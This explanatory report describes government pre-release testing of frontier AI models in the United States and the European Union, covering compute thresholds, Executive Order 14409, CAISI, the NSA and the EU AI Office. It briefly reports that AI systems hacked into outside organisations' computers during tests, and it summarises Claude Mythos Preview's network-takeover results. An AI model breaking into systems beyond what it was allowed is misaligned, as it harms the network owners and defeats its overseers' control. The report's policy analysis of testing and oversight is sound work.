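# Government safety testing of frontier AI models before release in the United States and the European Union

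## What testing before release is and who carries it out

Testing before release means examining a new AI model, before the public can use it, for abilities that could do serious harm and for weaknesses in its safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Official texts often call this testing "pre-deployment evaluation". AI companies do much of it themselves. In the last few years governments have joined in, the United States and Britain through agreements with the companies and the European Union through a law.

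Governments concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that roughly match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of their time. The same model may draft a contract, explain a chemistry paper and write an attack on a computer network, so testers can infer little about its dangers from its intended use. The standard for a frontier model rises as models improve, so one that deserved close study two years ago may be unremarkable now.

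### What counts as release

Developers rarely release a new model to everyone at once. Company staff usually use it first, to write code or do further AI research. The company may then give selected partners access. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, did this with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It started with roughly 50 organisations and announced about 150 more in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By October it had a standing programme with three tiers of access, which security teams can apply for.

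Public access comes next for most models. Anyone with an account can use the model through an app or a programming interface, but the model stays on computers that the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, tighten the filters or switch the model off. A developer gives up that control by publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download the model, run it and train the safeguards out of it.

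How early a test takes place depends on which of these stages counts as "release". Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for voluntary government access for up to 30 days before a developer gives a model to "other trusted partners". That period may end well before the public gets the model. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would have government evaluators test models even earlier, before the developer starts using them internally.

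### Why before, and what is left for after

The main reason to test a model before release is that some releases can't be undone, because nobody can recall published weights. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but by then attackers may have had access to it for weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a review window gives agencies time to probe a model for offensive and defensive uses, which may reveal weaknesses and routes to abuse sooner. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers also frequently give the US testing body versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what the model would do for someone who got past its protections.

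Testing after release is still useful, and sometimes it is all that a government can do. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US government assessed it afterwards. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by less than they used to. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, hack about as well as closed frontier models that are four to seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays about the same, withholding a dangerous closed model from the public gives defenders some months to prepare before a downloadable model with similar skills is likely to be in circulation.

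A test just before release also cannot prevent damage that a model does earlier, in its developer's own test environment. Disclosures in the summer of 2026 showed that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked into other organisations' computers during tests. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) uses these incidents to argue for public, standardised testing tools built where the development is happening.

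### What governments test for

Testing focuses mainly on three kinds of harm. The first is help with cyberattacks, where a model finds software flaws and works out how to exploit them, or carries out an intrusion itself. The second is help with biological and chemical weapons. Testers often try to measure the model's "uplift", which is how much more a person can achieve with it than with the other resources at hand. US officials are still working out how to measure uplift, and in November they released NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The third is loss of human control, where a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably notice or stop it.

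The US government has not given the three risks equal weight. The testing body's mandate, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, directs it to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and does not mention control. Executive Order 14409 is narrower still and applies to models based only on their hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a continuing shift from "AI safety", meaning making models act on human values, towards "AI security". The summer's incidents make that division hard to maintain, because a model that breaks into a stranger's network during a test is both a cybersecurity problem and a control problem.

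### Why the subject became urgent in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not put the model on general sale. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic instead began *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), which let selected technology and security firms use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

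Anthropic's caution looks reasonable on those numbers, but it also let one company decide which firms would get a large head start in defending themselves. The White House, which had favoured speed over rules, changed course within weeks. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a day after reports that the administration was considering clearing models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called it a sharp change. The executive order followed on 2 June. An earlier draft had asked for access up to 90 days ahead, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico.

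Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2026 regardless of Mythos. So within about four months, the United States and the EU both acquired new means of examining frontier models, though only the United States did so in a hurry.

### Four activities that people often confuse

News reports use "safety testing" for several different things, and Mythos is a convenient case for separating them.

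Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview itself and published the results in a model card, a developer's report on what a model can do and how risky it is. The 244-page card was the company's first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Developers know their models best and can test them throughout training, but they also have a financial interest in the results.

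A private evaluator is a company or nonprofit outside the developer. It usually gets access by agreement with the developer, and the terms limit what it can examine and publish. This kind of work is about to grow in the United States, where the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

In a government test, public employees examine the model and reach their own finding. Britain's AI Security Institute did this with Mythos and described the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the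 takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

None of that amounted to government approval, which is a legal decision that a developer may go ahead. Neither testing nor a bad test result implies such a decision. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Approval can also be required without government testing. Another bill before Congress, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release but leave the testing to independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does,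 which suggests that testing and approval are less separate in practice than in the order's text. The main evidence is the restrictions that the administration placed on Anthropic in June 2026.

### The institutions

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the US government's unclassified tests. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency within the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directed the agency to adopt the term "super intelligence", according to NIST's *Super intelligence* page. Many writers still use the older abbreviation. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026,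 all under voluntary agreements, and it cannot compel a developer to do anything. Its mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments, which could make it awkward to share its work with a European regulator one day.

CAISI formally answers to the Commerce Secretary, but the White House has been drawing it closer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A month later ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the findings, while others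 expect the move to bring the centre influence and perhaps money. CAISI could benefit from both, as it has $10 million a year and no permanent director. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform. It still issues public guidance, such as the November draft on uplift.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, handles the classified part of testing. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models", the category for which the government seeks early access. The director also helps build the secret test used to make that decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both helps set the standard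 and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. The order does not give the NSA the power to make a developer hand over a model.

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose models, and it is the only one of these bodies with real power to compel developers. Since August it has been able to demand documents and access to a model, and to require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can fine developers that do not comply. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, doubts that the office has enough staff. The unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

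Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is outside the US and EU systems but works closely with American developers. Its website describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) suggests that its directors also have direct access to the prime minister. It tests by agreement and cannot compel access to models. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, which partly explains why so much of the public evidence on frontier models is British. Ros Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate amid growing calls for regulation.

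### Five steps from model to decision

Testing follows the same five steps whichever body carries it out. First, someone chooses which models to test, since no government has the staff to examine them all. Second, the testers get access to the model. They can do very different examinations with a chat window, a version without safeguards or a copy of the weights. Third, they test the model.

The next step is to judge how dangerous the results show the model to be. Three complete takeovers in ten attempts on an undefended network is a clear measurement, but people can reasonably disagree about how much danger it implies for a hospital or a bank. Finally, someone decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Anthropic made that decision for Mythos in April 2026.

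## Deciding which models to test

To decide which models to test, the EU looks first at how much computation went into training a model, while the United States looks at how well the model can hack.

### The EU's compute line

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the developers of "systemic-risk models", its category for the most capable general-purpose models. To belong in this category, a model must "match or exceed" what the most advanced models can do. Because that is hard to establish early, the EU presumes that a model is capable enough once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

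Developers have to report these models themselves. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives them two weeks from the day the model passes the threshold, or from the day they know that it will. They usually know beforehand, because companies reserve computing power well before they use it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask developers to estimate the total computing power before the main training run begins, and to report the model then if the estimate is over the threshold, so the AI Office can learn of a model months before there is anything to test.

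A developer may argue that its model exceeds the threshold but is not among the most advanced. The developer must prove this, and can submit benchmark scores, including forecasts for a model still in training. It cannot cite its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing a risk that the model still poses. The duties apply while officials consider the argument, so a developer cannot delay them by making a weak one.

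The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy, begins with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the training data, the computation or its estimated cost, and the types of input and output. The Commission's *Recital 111* page also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and its access to tools. User numbers are little help before release, when a model has hardly any users. Autonomy and tool access are more useful, and the Commission says in its FAQ that they can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. A developer with new reasons to dispute a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

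Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The duties for these models apply to a model as soon as it passes 10^25 floating-point operations in training, even if it is not on the list.

### Estimating a training run

For many large language models the guidelines offer a simple estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

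A token is a word or part of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition). The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how to correct the parameters, which takes about four more.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

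6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is more than three times the EU threshold, so the model could be classed as a systemic risk and its developer would have to notify the Commission. The figure is well below 10^26, the threshold above which President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, finds the same threshold in a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, and in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

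The formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses every parameter to process each token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model above used a tenth of its parameters per token, its training would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold despite the model's size.

Developers can instead calculate the total number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. One example in the guidelines assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip runs at half its top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would pass 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks.

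The European Commission wants developers to count all computation that added to a model's capabilities, including the computation used for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) and for generating private training data with other models. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests and exploratory research.

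The official total may also leave out the training of a parent model in "distillation", where a model learns from the output of another, usually larger one. A distilled model can therefore gain much of its parent's skill and still have a low total. The Commission also accepts an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

### What efficiency does to a fixed line

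Training methods keep improving, so developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, of December 2025, put the gain at about sixfold a year. This is what that rate would do to three training runs:

| Operations needed now | For the same ability a year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (the EU line) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
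| 3.6 × 10^25 (the example above) | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 (the 2023 US line) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

In under nine months, a developer could match the example model while staying below the EU threshold. For a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today, this would take about 15 months. The real rate of efficiency improvement surely differs between skills and companies. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, matching the example model below the threshold would take about 14 months.

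Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations. The 2023 US threshold would have missed those models. The statement is weaker evidence against the EU's threshold, because a model under 10^26 may still be over 10^25. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that a regulator would have difficulty using outside estimates to identify a developer that hasn't reported its model.

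The Commission must by law amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but there are good reasons to move it in either direction. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. Many of those models will presumably be well behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But efficiency gains also mean that models with dangerous abilities can be trained with less and less compute, so there is a case for lowering it. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt many ordinary models, but also the frontier models that Kaplan described.

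At the time of Bertuzzi's report, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, which was still 10^25 in late July. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year and systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside. This seems a poor choice of priorities, because the criteria are the EU's only way to cover a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, wherever it is set.

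The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy", and it has other options to draw on. Its Joint Research Centre convened experts from around the world, who wrote six reports on compute thresholds and other ways of classifying models (JRC, 2025).

### The American hacking test

Executive Order 14409 uses a benchmark of models' hacking ability instead of the proxy. Section 3(a), as printed in the Federal Register, requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, to develop the benchmark, which is classified. The three agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director must consult CISA's director, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser before deciding whether a model qualifies. A developer can ask the government whether a model still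 under development qualifies.

The order does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service noted in July. The agencies had until 1 August to decide on a definition, and by then the White House had decided to keep the whole framework secret, according to De Mooy. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials can choose whether to tell a developer how its own model did.

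This approach is attractive because it measures one of the dangers that governments care about. It can cover a model that hacks well after a small training run and leave out a huge model that hacks badly. The test should also pick up improvements from post-training, the later stages in which developers refine a model's behaviour and skills, often using little computation. Keeping the tasks secret also helps, because developers cannot easily train a model to score low on tasks they have never seen.

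But the test needs a model that at least partly works, so it cannot give the early notice that the EU gets from an estimate made before training. A model that is good at hacking may also get a low score if the testers fail to bring out what it can do.

### Which models slip through and which get caught

The most serious mistake is to miss a dangerous model, and the EU is most likely to miss one that was trained efficiently, using fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 51 of the AI Act covers any model with sufficiently high capabilities, whatever its compute, and on a literal reading Article 52 would require the developer to report it. In practice, the Commission does not expect developers below that threshold to notify it unless it has designated their model. It has to notice such a model itself or wait for the scientific panel to raise an alert, and by then the model may be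 on sale.

The United States is most likely to miss a model that is dangerous for reasons other than hacking. A model that is very helpful for work on a pathogen but writes poor exploits would fall outside the definition. CAISI could still examine it under its separate agreements with developers, which also cover biological and chemical risks.

Specialised models could fall outside both systems. The EU's duties apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can produce language or turn text into images or video. It excludes narrow models, such as one trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech, and models built solely to play chess or simulate the weather. By the same reasoning, a model that only designs proteins would probably be excluded, however dangerous some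 of its designs might be, and it would also score very low on a hacking benchmark.

Both governments also assess models one at a time, which De Mooy considers a structural gap. Risk increasingly comes from several models working together, sharing memory and using each other's tools, and models that pass individually could be dangerous in combination.

Covering a harmless model is a smaller mistake than missing a dangerous one, but it creates unnecessary work. In the EU, the developer of a large, mediocre model has to carry out the full risk assessment or persuade officials that the model is behind the frontier. Each case also takes up time at an understaffed office. Outsiders can't judge how often the American test covers harmless models, because the threshold is secret. A model can also be good at hacking without being likely to cause harm, since people who repair flaws can use the same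 skill to find them.

The two systems differ most in how much uncertainty they leave developers. A company planning a training run in Europe can use the multiplication above to tell whether its model is covered, except in borderline cases, while in the United States it can only ask. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether its model will be reviewed. De Mooy draws a comparison with export controls, which have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. For AI, De Mooy suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by secret tests.

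A compute threshold is an easy way to decide which training runs to watch, and it doesn't have to be very accurate if a test of ability follows. Combining the two would be better than the present system in either the United States or the European Union. Publishing only a threshold for hacking ability would help less, because developers can't be sure how well a model will hack before they train it.

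### Modified, open-weight and internal models

Developers keep changing their models after release, so a regulator has to decide when an altered model is a new one. The European Commission treats every version that a company derives from the same main training run as a single model, even if the company sells it under a new name. Computation used in later training counts toward that model's total. A developer that uses 8 × 10^24 operations in the main run and 3 × 10^24 in later training therefore has to notify the Commission when the total passes the threshold of 10^25.

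The same rule can give some new releases more time to comply with the Act. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission acknowledges that a release in late 2026 may still benefit from that delay if it descends from an old enough training run. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a release qualifies, because that can depend on unpublished details of its training.

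If a different company modifies the model, it becomes the model's "provider", the Act's term for the responsible developer, only when the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission treats a modification as significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations for the 400-billion-parameter model. A company that cannot know or estimate the original figure uses a third of the general threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is lower in this case. The Commission concedes that few modifications come near either number. Someone who trains the safeguards out of a downloaded model needs only a tiny fraction of that computation, and so would not become its provider under this guide.

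The American order has no rule for modified models, so it does not require a second test after a change. The NSA could still run its benchmark on the new version and would directly see any gain in hacking ability.

Open-weight models in the EU's systemic-risk category get no special treatment. Smaller ones are exempt from some of the paperwork if their licence is truly open and their developers do not make money from them. Publishing weights free of charge can still count as putting a model on the market, and the law applies to developers outside Europe, so on paper it covers a Chinese company that releases a large model for download. The American definition could cover the same model, but the framework is voluntary, and a foreign developer has little reason to offer its model to the NSA. The agency can test the weights once they are public, but by then early access is no longer useful.

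Models that a company keeps for its own staff are the hardest case. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that systemic-risk models do not qualify for the exception for purely internal use. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Much of what an AI company does with an unreleased model fits that description, especially if it runs the model only in California. How far the law applies to such a company is therefore debatable, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

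In the United States, the definition of a covered frontier model depends only on the model's abilities, so a model used only inside the company could meet it. But the period of government access starts only if the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners.

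## How the US government gets access before release

No federal law gives an American agency a general right to examine an AI model before its release. The government sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them.

### The 2023 order and the first agreements

The US government came closest to requiring access with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. It applied to companies that used, or planned to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their own safety tests, but they did not have to hand over the model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department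 proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The government kept its access to models because that came from separate agreements. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, had signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (29 August 2024) outlines the terms. The institute would get access to "major new models" before and after their public release, and would study with each company how to measure and reduce the risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

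The announcement did not define a "major" model or mention a minimum testing period. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have stopped cooperating without breaking the law. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

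### CAISI's agreements in 2026

CAISI now has agreements with at least five developers. It announced those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. Officials had renegotiated the memoranda to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The stated purpose has shifted accordingly. In 2024 the institute's stated aim was to "advance the science of AI safety", while NIST now lists understanding "the state of international AI competition" among the benefits.

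The agreements cover testing before public release, further assessment after it, and joint research. Some of the 40-odd evaluations CAISI had completed by May were of state-of-the-art models still unreleased. For many of its tests, CAISI gets versions with weakened safeguards, because if an ordinary version refused a request, testers would not learn whether the model could have written an attack.

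The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so evaluators can use material that they could not put on an ordinary network. Specialists from other agencies may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. CAISI has $10 million a year and could hardly employ its own experts on every kind of weapon, so this outside expertise is valuable.

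NIST announced these agreements without publishing their texts, so outsiders cannot tell how long CAISI may keep a model or what it must do with its copy afterwards. On 11 May the Commerce Department's page about the three new agreements disappeared, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Its address first led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. Little information was lost, since NIST's own announcement is still available.

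### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites companies to provide the government with the model itself. Biden's order, which Trump revoked on the first day of his new term, had required them to provide information. The new order is therefore only partly a return to Biden's policy, though PPC Land (2026) called it "a full circle, completed in 17 months".

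The order places duties on federal agencies but none on developers. It directs the agencies to design a framework through which developers "would be able to" ask whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, give the government access to it, and help choose which organisations, called trusted partners, will get the model before its general release.

The access period lasts at most 30 days and runs "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", in the Federal Register's text, so it ends when the partners get the model rather than when the public does. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview before the order existed, but its dates illustrate the gap. If the order had applied and the first partners had received the model on the day of the announcement, 7 April, the government's period would have run from 8 March at the earliest until that day. Those partners included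 big technology companies and banks, according to Fortune (2026). The 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June would have joined eight weeks after the period ended. A public release would have come later still, and a developer can change a model considerably in that time.

Thirty days is also the maximum. A developer that gave the government two days would comply with the order, and it would not have to wait for the results. If a developer skipped the partner stage and released a model directly to the public, the order, read literally, would provide no date to count back from.

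The timing makes more sense as part of a plan for cyber defence. The order directs CISA to help bring covered models to operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The government would examine a model first, defenders would then use it to repair their systems, and the public would get it last. This sequence is reasonable for a model that is good at hacking, but the government would not test the version released to the public unless the developer also had an agreement with CAISI.

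### Protecting a model in government hands

Because an unreleased model is one of a developer's most valuable assets, the order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, and leaves the details to the framework. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, and that companies may also face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data. The order creates no enforceable rights, so if an agency let a model leak, the developer would have to rely on a separate contract or some other law to sue.

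The limit on use may prove as important as the protection against theft. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Some of the agencies that examine a new model will therefore also want to use it. The order's text does not settle whether officials may use a model in a real operation if the developer lent it for testing.

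The order's denial of any licensing power applies only to the section on frontier models and takes away no power that the government has under other laws. The administration restricted Anthropic's models later that same month. The large developers nevertheless welcomed the order, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called it an important step. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways the voluntary design could fail: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Since the large developers welcomed the order, a refusal by one of the big American companies seems the smallest of these concerns.

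### How CAISI and the NSA divide the work

The order left CAISI's agreements in place, so the government can now examine the same unreleased model with both CAISI's broader tests and the NSA's classified hacking benchmark.

The order gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, a small part. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the design of the benchmark and the framework, and they only have to consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model is covered and must consult other bodies, but not the Commerce Department. Yet the Commerce Secretary has made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. A developer probably deals with CAISI about most tests and with the NSA about the classified one. CAISI and the NSA can also discuss their work through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the NSA joined as a founding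 member in 2024. Neither the order nor NIST's announcement explains whether a developer can hand over a model once for both, or what happens if the two reach different conclusions.

The NSA is well placed to help because it knows how skilled attackers work and has cleared staff and secure computers. But its job also includes breaking into foreign networks, so a model that hacks well is a potential tool for it as well as a danger. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to lead, "where it can be seen and questioned". CAISI would be the obvious candidate, but it no longer publishes its reports on the safety of particular models, which makes this argument less convincing.

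### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had read it or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August, the administration presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at a White House meeting, and the companies agreed to it.

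Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people whose accounts Nolan (2026) collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers models that have state-of-the-art abilities, pose a risk to national security, and are closed, meaning the developer does not publish the weights. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies review it.

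If these accounts are right, the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which the order's definition could cover. The omission matters most for American companies that publish weights, since Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer anyway.

Officials also reportedly told companies to submit a model as close to launch-ready as possible. The test results then apply to something very like the finished product, but the developer has little time left to correct a serious problem and may already have announced a launch date.

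During the review, the model is to stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. That would be a big step because it would restrict internal use of an unreleased model, which most AI oversight proposals do not do. But the order asks for protection against insider risk, so the word could just as well refer to government employees, and only the text of the framework would settle which is meant.

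CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and there has been no report of its publication since then.

### Who gains from the secrecy

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House to ask for the framework's text. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had shown the framework only to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

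The signatories argue that this entrenches the largest companies, and it plausibly could. A company that knows the procedure can plan a launch around it, while a competitor may find out late that officials want a month's access to its model. Nolan reports that open-source companies also worry that customers may come to prefer closed models they regard as "government-approved". A company that works with open weights may not even be able to submit its model. Others told Nolan that the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether customers learn which models have been reviewed, and the public doesn't know whether they will.

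The choice of trusted partners raises a similar problem for businesses that use AI. A bank with early access to a model that is good at hacking can fix its software weeks before a competitor can. The Federation of American Scientists points out that no public criteria exist for becoming a partner, and it proposes that NIST publish some, based on the functions an organisation performs.

Officials have a much stronger case for keeping the benchmark itself classified. A realistic hacking test may include software flaws that nobody has repaired yet, or techniques that the NSA uses or has seen foreign spies use. Publishing those tasks would give attackers the help that the government does not want models to provide. Published tasks also end up in training data, so a model may score well because it has memorised the answers. A foreign government could even learn from the threshold which attacks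 American agencies consider difficult.

None of this justifies hiding how long a review lasts, who carries it out or how a small company can apply. The order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified, so the government chose to keep the rest of the framework from the public. Officials could also let outsiders check the benchmark without publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities, already work with the agencies and do not depend on money from AI developers. An extra assessor would add time and cost, as the proposal concedes, and this could be a problem when a review can last at most 30 days.

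### The White House Accord

Trump and senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but do not appear in the announcements of CAISI's agreements.

The Accord is two pages long and describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

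1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they act as intended) during training and deployment. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
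4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

None of these layers gives the government access to a model. The design resembles how large companies check their financial accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee.

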